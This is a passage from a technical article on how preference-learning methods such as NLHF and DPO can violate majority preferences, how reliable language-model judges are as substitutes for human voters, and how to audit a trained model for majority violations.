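NLHF is monotonic for all profiles if and only if τ is at least 3/8. If every voter ranks all the answers, with or without ties, 1/8 is enough. Munos and colleagues used 0.008, which is far below both thresholds.

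A variant of the colour example shows how the failure arises. Three people rank blue over red over green, one ranks red over green over blue, and one ranks red over blue over green. The last person then moves blue from second place to first, which raises blue's margin over red from 0.2 to 0.6 and leaves the other margins unchanged. With τ = 0.01 and a starting model that nearly always answers "green", the equilibrium changes as follows.

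| | Starting probability | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 10^−14 | 49% | 32% |
| Green | Almost 1 | 43% | 65% |
| Red | 10^−16 | 8% | 3% |

Blue now has four first-place votes out of five instead of three, but its probability falls by a third because the mix of opponents changes. Green loses to red unanimously, so red's presence in the policy lowers green's probability more than blue's. When blue's lead over red grows, red becomes rarer, so green's probability rises and blue's falls.

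This also happens with real rankings. On one CoVal profile, with Qwen2.5's starting probabilities, an answer's probability falls from 59 to 45 per cent when a single participant ranks it higher.

The higher bound, 3/8, is relevant to much preference data because the proof that nothing lower is enough uses annotators who each compare only one pair of answers, as often happens when different people label different pairs. But a penalty that large leaves the votes with little influence. With two answers, even a unanimous vote multiplies the winner's odds by only 3.8 at τ = 3/8, compared with 55 at τ = 1/8. For the original five people and a starting model that gives each colour a probability of one third, τ = 1/8 yields blue 59 per cent of the time, red 35 per cent and green 7 per cent. To guarantee monotonicity, a developer using NLHF must therefore give up most of the method's tendency to select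 the Condorcet winner.

### When a new supporter lowers an answer's probability

DPO always passes the monotonicity test but can fail the test in which a voter joins. In the proof by Holliday and colleagues, with colours in place of letters, three people rank the answers: red over blue over green, blue over red over green, and blue over green over red. A fourth person joins and ranks red over green over blue. The share preferring red to green rises from two thirds to three quarters, yet red's fitted lead over green shrinks from 1.145 to 1.099.

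This happens because green had lost every vote against blue, the strongest answer, until the newcomer chose green over blue. That vote raises green's score in the Bradley-Terry fit, and the increase outweighs the effect of red's extra vote against green.

The change is small, but a low β magnifies it. At β = 0.1, training multiplies red's odds against green by about 94,000 before the change and 59,000 after it. If the starting model gives green 75,000 times as often as red and almost never gives blue, adding a person who ranks red first lowers red's probability from 56 to 44 per cent.

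DPO ranks answers by Borda count when the starting model is uniform, but it can respond to new voters differently from the Borda count. The Borda rule in the table cannot fail this way, because a new voter who ranks an answer first adds more to its total than to any other. IPO also uses Borda scores, but as averages instead of totals, so a new supporter who ranks a rival close behind can reduce the favourite's average lead. Holliday and colleagues propose a version called Borda-IPO, which first makes one pass through the data to add up the Borda votes and then trains towards differences between those totals. It satisfies all three properties, but it would still favour red over blue for the original five people, given a uniform starting model.

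NLHF fails the involvement test at every value of τ, even when everyone agrees on the best answer. Suppose two people rank A over C over B over D, and a third joins who ranks A over D over B over C. With a uniform reference policy, A's probability falls because the third ranking makes the three losing answers more evenly matched, and the penalty favours spreading probability across them. Failures of this kind are common among Condorcet-consistent rules.

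### The order and number of training stages

Developers often train a model on one batch of preferences and then use the result as the reference policy for the next. DPO multiplies the probabilities by factors that are fixed for each batch, so the order of the batches makes no difference. The order can matter with NLHF because its factors depend on the policy itself.

Holliday and colleagues split the voters in one CoVal profile into two groups and calculated the result of training on one group and then the other, from a uniform start with τ = 0.01. One order gives 98 per cent of the probability to one answer, while the reverse order, with the same votes, gives practically all of it to a different answer.

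The number of stages matters for both methods because each new stage changes the reference policy. If blue and red are the only options, two NLHF stages at τ = 0.01 on the same votes have the same effect as one stage at τ = 0.005. In the example with a starting handicap of a million to one, the second stage raises blue from 2 per cent to 99.8 per cent. The inequality derived above applies at every stage, so with exact votes and a fixed list, enough stages bring any Condorcet winner's probability close to 1. Each DPO stage on the five people's pooled votes instead multiplies red's odds relative to blue by 21.

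### How often the failures occur in CoVal

To measure how common these failures are, Holliday and colleagues changed or removed one voter at a time in the CoVal profiles. They counted a failure only if an answer's probability moved in the wrong direction by at least one percentage point. Their main figures use only profiles that are sensitive to a single voter, meaning that some such change moves the relevant answer's probability by at least one point in either direction. They applied this restriction because a low failure rate would not be reassuring if it occurred only because one voter rarely makes any difference.

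The table gives the number of profiles with a failure out of the number sensitive to a single voter, with τ = 0.01 for NLHF and β = 0.1 for DPO.

| Failure | Mistral Nemo | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity, NLHF | 14 of 211 (6.6%) | 8 of 171 (4.7%) | 6 of 172 (3.5%) |
| Involvement, NLHF | 15 of 148 (10.1%) | 6 of 110 (5.5%) | 5 of 123 (4.1%) |
| Involvement, DPO | 22 of 158 (13.9%) | 16 of 105 (15.2%) | 21 of 107 (19.6%) |

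As a share of all profiles, the rates are 0.4 to 1.1 per cent for NLHF and 1.2 to 1.7 per cent for DPO, depending on the penalty. No NLHF monotonicity failures appear in the data at τ = 0.05 or above, even though the theorem allows them at that value. Involvement failures reach about 18 per cent of sensitive profiles for NLHF at very small τ, and 22 per cent for DPO at β = 0.5.

The median failure moves an answer's probability by roughly 5 to 10 percentage points, a large change for one voter out of 17. Some failures are much larger. In one profile, adding a voter who ranks an answer last raises that answer's DPO probability from 7 per cent to more than 99 per cent.

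DPO's large failures depend on lopsided reference probabilities. With a uniform reference policy, its failures are negligible, while NLHF still has large ones. Taking the square root of the reference probabilities makes them less lopsided, but every type of failure still occurred when the researchers repeated the tests with this change.

Order effects are more common. At τ = 0.01, at least 18 to 21 per cent of all 1,399 profiles contain a split of the voters for which the order of NLHF stages matters. In the median case, changing the order moves at least 35 per cent of the probability to different answers. These shares are lower bounds because the researchers kept voters with identical rankings together and skipped profiles with more than 12 different rankings. But they searched for splits where the order matters, and a developer's actual batches might not divide the voters that way.

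### Training runs compared with the theory

These figures all describe exact solutions, which real training may not reach. Holliday and colleagues therefore trained the three models on every profile for which the theory predicts a noticeable change, using a separate small set of added weights for each profile. They did 520 runs with DPO and 715 with Nash-MD, the NLHF algorithm.

The results of DPO training closely matched the formula, even where it predicted large changes. Of the 67 involvement failures that the theory predicted, 65 appeared in the trained models. DPO training therefore produces these failures in practice, at least when a model learns from one profile at a time.

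When the researchers trained Qwen2.5 on all 154 of its selected profiles together, the results matched the formula less closely than in the separate runs, especially where the formula predicted large changes. On some profiles, the most probable answer was not the one the theory predicted. The joint run is closer to normal practice than the separate runs, because developers train on thousands of prompts together.

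Nash-MD's results matched the theory on most profiles but were far off on some. In the worst cases, the exact equilibrium puts almost all the probability on an answer that voters strongly support but the starting model almost never produces. Nash-MD instead moved the probability to an answer that was more likely under the starting model. Changing the training settings did not remove these errors, and training for 1,000 steps instead of 300 did not reliably help.

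A likely cause is that reinforcement learning adjusts each answer in proportion to how often the policy gives it. An answer with a probability of 10^−20 gets practically no adjustment, however many people prefer it. DPO avoids this problem because it trains on every recorded comparison, including those between answers the model would never write. In practice, the starting model can keep NLHF from selecting a Condorcet winner even when the penalty is small enough that NLHF would select it in theory.

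The choice of opponent may also have contributed. The runs used a mixture coefficient of zero, which, as Munos and colleagues define it, makes the opponent a copy of the current policy. They do not expect this version to converge to the equilibrium. In their summarisation experiment, with a larger language model as judge, it won 49 per cent of contests against an RLHF model, while a version whose opponent leaned slightly towards the reference policy won 60 per cent.

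Order effects also appeared in the trained models. Reversing the two Nash-MD stages produced a large difference in at least a third of the cases where the theory predicted an order effect, although the theory did not predict its size well. Small errors in the first stage grew in the second.

Holliday and colleagues are unsure how much the rarer failures matter. On one view, breaking monotonicity or involvement is a serious problem for a voting rule only if it happens often. On another, a single failure suggests that the rule picks winners on a mistaken principle, which casts doubt on its choices even where no failure is visible. They think the failures should make developers more modest about how well DPO or NLHF reflects people's preferences, but they do not conclude that either method is fundamentally misconceived.

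The frequency view seems reasonable for monotonicity, since NLHF failed on at most 14 of 1,399 profiles at τ = 0.01. It is less reassuring about the order of stages, where the effects are common and large. The researchers also question others' argument for NLHF that maximal lotteries are the only rule to satisfy an attractive set of axioms. They do not find those axioms clearly more compelling than monotonicity, which maximal lotteries violate. Because Nash-MD does not reliably reach the NLHF equilibrium, theorems about that equilibrium are weak grounds for choosing Nash-MD.

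## Replacing human voters with model judges

Majority guarantees require more votes than people can supply. By the bound given earlier, finding the majority preference for every pair among 64 answers to one prompt could take about 720,000 human labels. A model judge can produce that many verdicts at a fraction of the price. But the guarantees then apply to the judge's verdicts, and they extend to people's preferences only if the judge's errors don't change the relevant majorities.

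### What a judge can stand in for

Developers can put a model judge in the place of human voters in three ways:

- **Predicting the majority.** The judge reads two answers and returns the one that most people would prefer, or an estimate of the share who would prefer it.
- **Simulating voters.** The model answers as many different people in turn, and a voting rule combines their answers.
- **Applying principles.** The model compares the answers under one written principle at a time, such as "prefer the more honest answer", and each principle counts as a voter, as in Hollender and Kraiczy's work on reward fitting.

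A judge that predicts every majority correctly supplies the majority labels that make reward fitting Condorcet-consistent when scores are unconstrained. NLHF also needs only the direction of each majority to find a Condorcet winner. The judge only has to be right about the winner's own contests, but even that is difficult. If a judge is right on 90 per cent of pairs and its errors are independent, a Condorcet winner keeps all its wins 81 per cent of the time against two rivals, and 0.13 per cent of the time against 63. The second figure is too low where the winner beats most rivals easily, because judges make fewer mistakes on lopsided pairs. Verdicts alone also omit the vote shares, so they cannot support proportional or welfare targets.

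Simulated voters who each return a full ranking form a preference profile, so every theorem about profiles applies to them, including theorems about proportional shares. The results carry over to real people only if the simulated electorate resembles the real one. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) cites evidence that model respondents' answers differ systematically from US census survey data and can flatten the differences within social groups. Flattening affects some guarantees more than others. If all five simulated people ranked blue first, blue would still be the Condorcet winner, but a proportional method would never answer "red". If the model instead gave one of blue's three supporters the same ranking as red's supporters, red would win by majority.

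With principles as voters, the Condorcet winner is the answer that most principles favour over each rival, and people's opinions enter only through the choice of principles. Suppose the principles are "be accurate", "be warm" and "be brief", and answer A is more accurate and warmer than B but longer. A wins by 2 to 1. If the developer replaces "be brief" with "be brief", "avoid repetition" and "come to the point", B wins by 3 to 2. Independence of clones does not prevent this, because it concerns duplicate candidates rather than duplicate voters.

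### Verdicts that form cycles

A judge's verdicts can contain cycles even if people's majorities do not. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (April 2026), Gupta and Kumar had four judges compare eight systems' summaries of 30 documents. Each judge saw every pair three times. The table gives the results for coherence.

| Judge | Triples that formed a cycle | Documents with at least one cycle | Worst document |
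|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8% | 33% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.4% | 47% | 7.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.2% | 50% | 14.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 4.1% | 50% | 30.4% |

The rates in the first column can be low while those in the second are high because each document's eight summaries contain 56 triples. A rate of 0.8 per cent therefore means roughly one cyclic triple for every two documents. Coin tosses would make a quarter of triples cyclic, or 14 per document on average, and Mistral Small produced 17 on its worst document.

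Gupta and Kumar then tried to repair the verdicts by finding the ranking that reversed the fewest of them. Compared with counting wins, this brought the ranking closer to people's for one judge, moved it further away for another, and made no difference for the other two. They conclude that the cycles are sparse noise, but the test looks too coarse to settle that. Its scores appear to come from one overall ranking of the eight systems, in which each change is a single pair trading places, whereas the cycles occur within individual documents. Making a judge consistent would also not be enough to make it agree with people, since Mistral Small's ranking had almost no relation to theirs under any method.

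These are older judges, but later models also make cyclic judgements. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycle rates of 4.7 per cent for GPT-4o, 12.2 per cent for Llama 4 and 15.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5. Ahmed and colleagues found cycles in 1.4 per cent of triples when they used PairRM, a preference model, to compare summaries.

Chawla and colleagues tested whether such inconsistencies are just noise around a single ranking. They asked seven models, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B, to compare every pair among 50 items in each of four tasks, using four wordings of the question and showing each pair in both orders. They then looked for violations of strong stochastic transitivity. The five people's votes also violate this condition, although they don't form a cycle. In nearly every case, the models' violations were larger than any single noisy ranking could explain,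 and they remained when the researchers held the wording and order fixed.

A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better. For Gemma 4 31B, one ranking was enough for dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, but choices between jokes needed about three. If this account is right, a judge sampled many times resembles a small electorate, and its cycles can arise the same way as Ana, Bob and Carla's. Repeated sampling removes cycles caused by random errors, but it only gives a more precise measurement of cycles caused by a mixture of rankings.

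*Who can we trust?* (2026) lists several methods that refine or combine verdicts to make them transitive. Such a method must overturn at least one verdict to break a cycle, but the cycle doesn't show which verdict people would reject. Only a cycle among the top answers can affect a Condorcet winner. If the judge's verdicts place people's majority favourite in such a cycle, NLHF will give some probability to other answers.

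### Verdicts that depend on the order

Suppose 55 per cent of people prefer A to B, and a judge estimates that share correctly except that it adds 10 points to whichever answer comes first. The judge gives A 65 per cent when A comes first but only 45 per cent when B does, so the predicted majority depends on the order. Its estimates for A over B with A first (65 per cent) and for B over A with B first (55 per cent) add up to 120 per cent instead of 100, which breaks the symmetry condition that Shi and colleagues require for Smith consistency.

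Averaging over the two orders, as described earlier, gives (65 + 45)/2 = 55 per cent, the true figure. If the bonus applies to the log-odds instead of the percentage, the average is no longer exact, but it is always on the correct side of 50 per cent. Averaging requires probabilities, because a judge that returns only its favoured answer picks A in one order and B in the other, which looks like a tie.

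*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured this bias in 21 judges on a standard set of chat answers. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and recorded how far the share of wins for the answer shown first was from 50 per cent. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. If the bonus were the same on every pair, eight of the 21 judges would have one large enough to reverse a 55 per cent majority. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were among the most biased judges, yet their verdicts hardly changed when the same test was repeated, so rerunning a judge does not reveal the bias.

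Results from autumn 2026 differ on how much position bias remains in model judges. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found that recent language models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, hardly ever changed their verdict when the answers swapped places, but that all eight typed decision models they tested did. Typed decision models return a probability for each option without writing any text and cost 37 times less, so developers may be tempted to use them for labelling in bulk. By contrast, *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found that swapping two summaries reversed between 24 per cent (GPT-OSS 120B) and 53 per cent (DeepSeek V3.1) of language models' forced choices.

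The two studies used different models, and their pairs probably differed in difficulty. Lukassen and colleagues used pairs in which one answer was known to be better. *Tampered ML* (2026) gave models a harder task, choosing between a research design and a version with a planted flaw. Even capable models often chose the sound design in only one of the two orders. When Claude Opus 4.6 did so, its explanation identified the flaw 92 per cent of the time, which suggests that most of these successes were not lucky guesses. The order of the options can therefore lead a judge to choose the worse one even when it can detect the difference. This is most likely in close contests, where a small error is enough to reverse a majority.

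The direction of the bias also varies. On summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 cases in which order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict. The model chose whichever summary came second in both orders in 794 of them, and whichever came first in only one. Norman and colleagues measured a bias of only 4.1 points for the same model on chat answers. A correction estimated on one task may therefore fail on another, whereas averaging the verdicts from both orders needs no estimate of the bias.

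### Errors that judges share

Swapping the order of two answers doesn't correct a judge's bias toward long answers, because each answer keeps its length. A common response is to have several different models vote. The argument for this is Condorcet's jury theorem, which applies to questions with a correct answer. If voters are independent and each is right with the same probability above one half, a majority is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100 per cent as the group grows. For a panel of judges, "right" can mean choosing the answer that most people prefer.

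Five independent judges who are each right 70 per cent of the time reach a correct majority when three, four or all five of them are right:

10 · 0.7³ · 0.3² + 5 · 0.7⁴ · 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84.

Now suppose that half the time all the judges share a single draw, which is right 70 per cent of the time. The panel's accuracy falls to 0.5 · 0.84 + 0.5 · 0.70 = 0.77.

| Judges | Always independent | Copying one draw half the time |
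|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 77% |
| 25 | 98% | 84% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 85% |

A shared bias does more damage than copying. If the human majority prefers the shorter of two responses but every judge favors longer ones, each judge might choose correctly only 40 per cent of the time. A majority vote of five independent judges is then correct 32 per cent of the time, and a vote of 101 judges about 2 per cent, so adding judges makes the wrong result more likely.

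Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independence a real panel has. Nine models from seven developers labelled the logical relation between pairs of sentences, and the correct label was the majority verdict of 100 people. The effective number of votes among k judges is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Kohli found φ = 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation no panel, however large, can be worth more than about 2.6. (In the copying example φ is 0.5, so the five judges are worth 1.7.)

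The panel of nine judges matched the human majority on 72.0 per cent of items. Its best member alone matched on 71.8 per cent, and a panel of independent judges with the same error rates would be expected to match on about 94 per cent. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Choosing one model from each developer did not help, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

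Kohli found much the same dependence between judges when they compared answers instead of labelling sentences. On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known labels, the panel was equivalent to 2.0 independent votes and was right 92.7 per cent of the time, while the best single judge was right 95.5 per cent. Lukassen and colleagues likewise report that the same prompts mislead both typed decision models and ordinary judges.

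A panel of judges with consistent rankings can also create a cycle, as Ana, Bob and Carla do.

### Calibrating judges on human labels

With some human labels, a developer can estimate each judge's accuracy and weight its vote accordingly. For independent judges and a question with two equally likely answers, the best weight is log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the judge's accuracy. Suppose one judge is right 90 per cent of the time and two others 60 per cent. A simple majority is right 79 per cent of the time. The weights are 2.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so the best judge always outvotes the other two, and the weighted vote is right 90 per cent of the time.

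Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, extends the jury theorem to panels of this kind. With these weights, the chance of a wrong decision is at most

½ · Π 2√(p(1 − p)), multiplied over all judges.

A judge that is right 30 per cent of the time reduces this bound as much as one that is right 70 per cent of the time, because its negative weight reverses its vote. Only a judge that is right exactly 50 per cent of the time does not reduce it. Li therefore advises developers to keep weak judges and calibrate the whole panel.

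The theorem assumes that the judges' errors are independent, which Kohli's results contradict. In Kohli's tests, standard weighting methods closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel and an independent one. Li reports large gains, but the figures are hard to accept. On one benchmark, the weighted panel was right 74 per cent of the time before calibration. If the other 26 per cent of pairs stayed wrong, the average log loss would be at least 0.18. The reported loss after calibration is 0.016, so calibration would have had to correct nearly every mistake by rescaling one combined score.

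A perfectly calibrated judge can still predict the wrong majority on individual pairs. Calibration means, for example, that across all the pairs where the judge gives its favoured answer 60 per cent, people prefer that answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Suppose the favoured answer is the longer one in half of those pairs, where only 45 per cent of people prefer it, and the shorter one in the other half, where 75 per cent do. The average is 60 per cent, so the judge is calibrated, but it predicts the wrong majority on every pair where it favours the longer answer. A Condorcet winner that loses even one contest this way is no longer the Condorcet winner under the judge's predictions. Calibrating separately by length would correct this example, but the developer has to know that length causes the bias.

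Selecting which pairs to compare can also make a calibrated judge miscalibrated. If a developer picks comparisons that look informative, and the answer the judge favours is the longer one in 80 per cent of them, people prefer that answer only 51 per cent of the time, although the judge still predicts 60 per cent. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore estimate the judge's bias and people's preferences together in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*.

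### Choosing which comparisons to label

Du and colleagues' method uses a small sample of human labels and chooses which comparisons to give the judge. It models the log-odds of a human choice as X · θ and of the judge's choice as X · θ + W · a. Here X describes the difference between the two answers, W describes features that may bias the judge, and θ and a are unknown weights.

Suppose X measures extra detail and W extra length. If the more detailed answer is always longer by the same amount, so that X = W = 1, the developer can estimate only the sum θ + a from the judge's labels, and collecting more labels won't separate a preference for detail (θ) from a bias towards length (a). If the more detailed answer is instead shorter by that amount in half the pairs, the developer can also estimate θ − a, and so solve for θ and a. The method looks for comparisons that separate the two, and gives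 priority to errors that would change the trained policy most.

The researchers tested it on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' answers, with 17 judges and between 32 and 512 human labels. It reduced a measure of the trained policy's loss by 29 per cent compared with a similar method that ignored the judge's bias when choosing pairs. The loss was measured against a reward fitted to other human votes. Accuracy at predicting people's actual choices rose only from 58.21 to 58.27 per cent. Although the method improves average performance, it does not protect the majority winner. It assumes the Bradley-Terry model, so for the five people choosing a colour, better estimates would still lead it to rank red above blue when all pairs are equally common.

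Other methods send selected comparisons to people. *AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) starts with a judge's verdicts and estimates the chance that a person would agree with each. People label uncertain cases over repeated rounds, and the method uses their labels to update its estimates for similar comparisons and reverse verdicts that now look wrong. On 2,949 coding comparisons, about 100 human labels raised GPT-5.4's agreement with people from 63.9 to 67.2 per cent. Simpler classifiers trained on 590 labels lowered agreement.

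Most of that gain probably comes from spreading the evidence rather than from how the human checks are chosen. In a separate test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the full method raised agreement from 63.6 to 66.9 per cent, and a version that chose the human checks at random still raised it to 66.4 per cent.

Agreement across all comparisons is again an average. If errors were independent, the gain for GPT-5.4 would raise a Condorcet winner's chance of keeping both its wins against two rivals only from 41 to 45 per cent. The human labels in such data usually come from one person per comparison, so a model that agrees with them may not agree with the majority. A scheme meant to protect the winner would concentrate labels on the leading answer's closest contests, of which there are at most 63 among 64 answers, with many people judging each.

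### Training against a set of plausible votes

Robust Nash Alignment (Ahmed et al., October 2026), described earlier, optimizes for the worst table of votes within a total KL divergence of ρ from the estimates. If people's true votes lie within that set, the solution is guaranteed at least its worst-case share of the votes against every rival, apart from the effect of the penalty for leaving the reference policy.

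This guarantee is about win rates, but it sometimes protects the majority winner too. If there is no penalty and every table in the set has the same Condorcet winner, the argument for ordinary NLHF applies to all the tables at once, and that winner receives all the probability.

Whether the condition holds depends on ρ. Moving a 60 per cent share to 50 per cent requires a divergence of 0.020, while moving a 55 per cent share to 50 per cent requires 0.005. With ρ = 0.01, blue's 60 per cent majorities are therefore safe, but a 55 per cent majority could be reversed, so the policy may start to hedge between answers.

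Finding the worst opponent and the worst table together is computationally hard in general. Ahmed and colleagues solve an easier game with four players: the policy, its opponent, the table of votes, and a variable that penalizes moving that table away from the estimates. Unless a further condition holds, the proven allowance for error is at least ρ/(4τ), where τ is the penalty weight. One experiment uses τ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.2, which makes the allowance at least 1, so the bound guarantees nothing because a share of the votes cannot exceed 1. They state that none of their experiments verifies the guarantee.

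The experiments suggest some practical benefit. In 60 artificial games, each a cycle of three answers with one very narrow majority, the robust policy had a better worst case than ordinary NLHF every time, provided the test allowed errors of the size assumed in training. A policy trained for much larger errors than the test allowed could do worse than ordinary NLHF, as happened with ρ = 0.4 when the test allowed only 0.05. The researchers also trained a small language model to write summaries, using PairRM's preferences, and had three other models compare the results with those of Nash-MD. The robust version won 58 to 73 per cent of contests in five of six comparisons and 49 per cent in the sixth. The judges took no part in training, but they are also language models and may share some of PairRM's errors.

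A limit on the total error works better when a few entries in the table are doubtful than when all of them share a bias. Suppose a bias shifts the estimate on each of the 2,016 pairs among 64 answers from a true 50 per cent to 60. The set contains the true votes only if the limit, ρ, is at least 41. With a limit that large, the worst-case table could also have unanimous defeats in place of more than 40 of the leading answer's 60 per cent majorities, so the method could no longer identify a winner.

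## Testing a trained model for majority violations

A developer can check whether a trained model respects majorities by finding an answer that people clearly prefer to the alternatives, then following it through each stage of training. The first stage where the answer loses its lead is where to look for the fault.

### Finding a majority winner to test against

The first part of the audit needs only people and answers.

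1. Fix the prompts in advance, so that nobody can pick the ones on which the trained model does well or badly.
2. Collect candidate answers to each prompt from the reference policy, the trained model and human writers.
3. Group the answers that say the same thing.
4. Have many people compare every pair of groups, choosing the wording and the order of the answers at random.
5. Compute each margin with a confidence interval, and keep the prompts on which one answer clearly beats every other.

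Take an invented prompt: "My neighbour's dog barks every night. What should I do?" The developer collects 12 answers, which fall into three groups: talk to the neighbour, leave a note, or report the dog to the council. Two hundred people compare each pair. (All the figures for this prompt are invented too.)

| Contest | Votes | Margin | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk over note | 120 to 80 | 0.20 | 0.03 to 0.37 |
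| Talk over report | 126 to 74 | 0.26 | 0.10 to 0.42 |
| Note over report | 184 to 16 | 0.84 | 0.75 to 0.93 |

With k labels for a pair, the interval around a margin m is approximately m ± 2.39 · √((1 − m²)/k). The multiplier is 2.39 instead of the usual 1.96 so that all three intervals contain their true margins at once with about 95 per cent probability, even though the same people judged every pair. Both of talk's intervals lie above zero, so talk is a clear Condorcet winner. With 100 labels per pair, the interval for talk over note would run from −0.03 to 0.43, so the developer would have to drop the prompt or collect more labels.

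Grouping answers that say the same thing prevents false ties. *Single-Winner Voting on Matchings* (2026) distinguishes strong Condorcet winners, which beat every rival, from weak ones, which may tie with some. If two wordings of "talk to the neighbour" were listed separately, people would split about evenly between them and neither would be a strong winner. Two texts belong in one group if most people are indifferent between them and both get similar votes against the same rival.

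Lopsided contests need fewer labels than close ones. *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (Saad, Thuot and Verzelen, 2026) shows how to save labels by using lopsided contests that don't involve the winner. Here, a few dozen labels would show that report loses to note, so report cannot be the winner. Once talk has beaten note, talk is the only candidate left. But this shortcut works only if a winner exists, which auditors cannot assume. Report might still beat talk and complete a cycle, so people must compare those two as well.

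Model judges can reduce the number of human labels needed, but their shared biases can reverse a majority. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, combine a judge's predictions with a correction estimated from human votes. They also prove a limit on these savings. If the chance of showing a pair to people shrinks to zero, no well-behaved estimate of its vote share can keep improving at the usual rate, even using a judge's predictions.

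The developer should report how many prompts dropped out, and why. The remaining prompts have wider majorities than those that dropped out, and a Borda-like method is more likely to miss a winner whose majorities are narrow. The failure rate on the remaining prompts may therefore understate the rate on close questions.

### Following the winner through training

The second part compares *talk* with its alternatives at four stages. Suppose the developer used RLHF with β = 0.1, and the training data contained 30 labels per pair for this prompt and close rewordings of it.

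| Stage | Talk | Note | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label tally: contests won | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward score | 1.1 | 1.4 | −0.1 |
| Probability before training | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Probability after training | 3% | 97% | Almost 0 |
| Sampled outputs, out of 200 | 9 | 183 | 0 |

By label count, talk beats note 17 to 13 and report 19 to 11, and note beats report 28 to 2. Talk, the majority's choice, is therefore still the winner in the training data.

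The reward model ranks note first, so talk loses its lead at this stage. The cause could be the pooled votes, which produce a Borda ranking, or the network's limited capacity. To tell these apart, the developer can fit a free score for each answer to the same tally. That fit also puts note ahead, by 0.25, so the pooled votes are enough to explain the error. If the free scores had put talk first, the network or its labels from other prompts would be the likelier cause.

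The audit votes support the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues divide preferences into four kinds: those that fit the Bradley-Terry model, those that don't fit it but contain no cycle, those with a cycle and a Condorcet winner, and those with a cycle and no Condorcet winner. The votes on the dog are of the second kind. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 60 per cent for talk over note and 92 per cent for note over report would imply about 95 per cent for talk over report, but the actual share is 63 per cent. Pooling the votes would have done no harm if they had fitted the model.

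The developer compares each candidate's probability under the reference policy and the trained model to separate the effect of training from the starting point. Both sets of probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1 over the listed candidates, as Holliday and colleagues did for CoVal. The odds of *note* over *talk* rise from 1.7 to 33, so training multiplied them by 20.

The developer draws 200 answers from the trained model and sorts them into the same groups. Only nine recommend talking to the neighbour. Eight fit none of the groups, a sign that the list of candidates was incomplete.

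Checking only the trained model's outputs can miss a fault in the reward model. If the reference policy had answered "talk" 99 per cent of the time and "note" 1 per cent, the same faulty reward model would have left "talk" at 83 per cent. The trained model would still usually give the majority's answer, even though training had made that answer less likely.

The next table lists the main suspects for each stage.

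| Where the winner first loses its lead | Main suspects |
|---|---|
| Label tally | Too few labels, or annotators who differ from the audit's voters |
| Reward ranking | Pooled votes, near-duplicate answers, or a limited reward network |
| Change in probability | A limited policy network, or training that stopped early |
| Sampled outputs | A reference policy that rarely gives the winner, or later training |

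For DPO, the developer would use β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) as the score, which merges the second and third stages. For NLHF, the second stage checks whether the preference model predicts the right winner in each contest involving talk. The developer should repeat the audit after fixing the first fault, because one fault can hide another in a later stage.

### How much tolerance to allow

A strict test would count a violation whenever the model's top answer differs from the one that won the sampled vote. Suppose 51 per cent of people prefer one of two answers, and the developer asks 25 of them. About 46 per cent of the time, most of those sampled will prefer the less popular answer, so a model that always returned the true majority's choice would fail the test on nearly half of such prompts.

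Dai and Fleisig build a tolerance into their definition of Condorcet consistency for reward models. They assume that each person i would score an answer a at r_i(a), a weighted sum of its features. A reward model f is ε-Condorcet consistent if, for every pair of answers a and a′,

E[r_i(a) − r_i(a′)] > ε implies f(a) − f(a′) > ε,

where E is the average over the whole population. Differences of ε or less impose no requirement. The definition covers answers that nobody has labelled and people whom the developer never asked.

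Dai and Fleisig intend the average to capture majority preference, but it measures how strongly people prefer a response rather than how many prefer it. Suppose the 60 per cent who prefer talk score it one point above note, and the other 40 per cent score it three points below. The average difference is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6. With ε = 0.2, the definition requires the reward model to put note ahead by more than 0.2. The reward model in the invented audit puts note ahead by 0.3, so it passes on this pair even though it contradicts the majority.

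The definition is also easier to satisfy than the usual one. A reward model that gives each answer its average score across the population satisfies it for every ε, and averages cannot form a cycle. The definition is a welfare target, so a developer who wants to protect majorities needs a version that counts votes.

One such version counts a violation only if the whole confidence interval for the winner's margin lies above ε and the reward model ranks a rival higher. The dog prompt counts as a violation at ε = 0.02 but not at ε = 0.1. Counting it at ε = 0.1 would take about 550 labels per pair if the vote shares stayed the same. The reward scores need a tolerance too. A lead of 0.3 for note over talk on one pair of texts would mean little if the lead changed sign between rewordings of the same advice.

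Results over many prompts are easier to interpret as a rate than as a pass or fail. If the reward model puts the winner first on 60 of 80 prompts, the rate is 75 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 65 to 83. A random ranking of three answers would put the winner first a third of the time.

### Why a high average win rate is not enough

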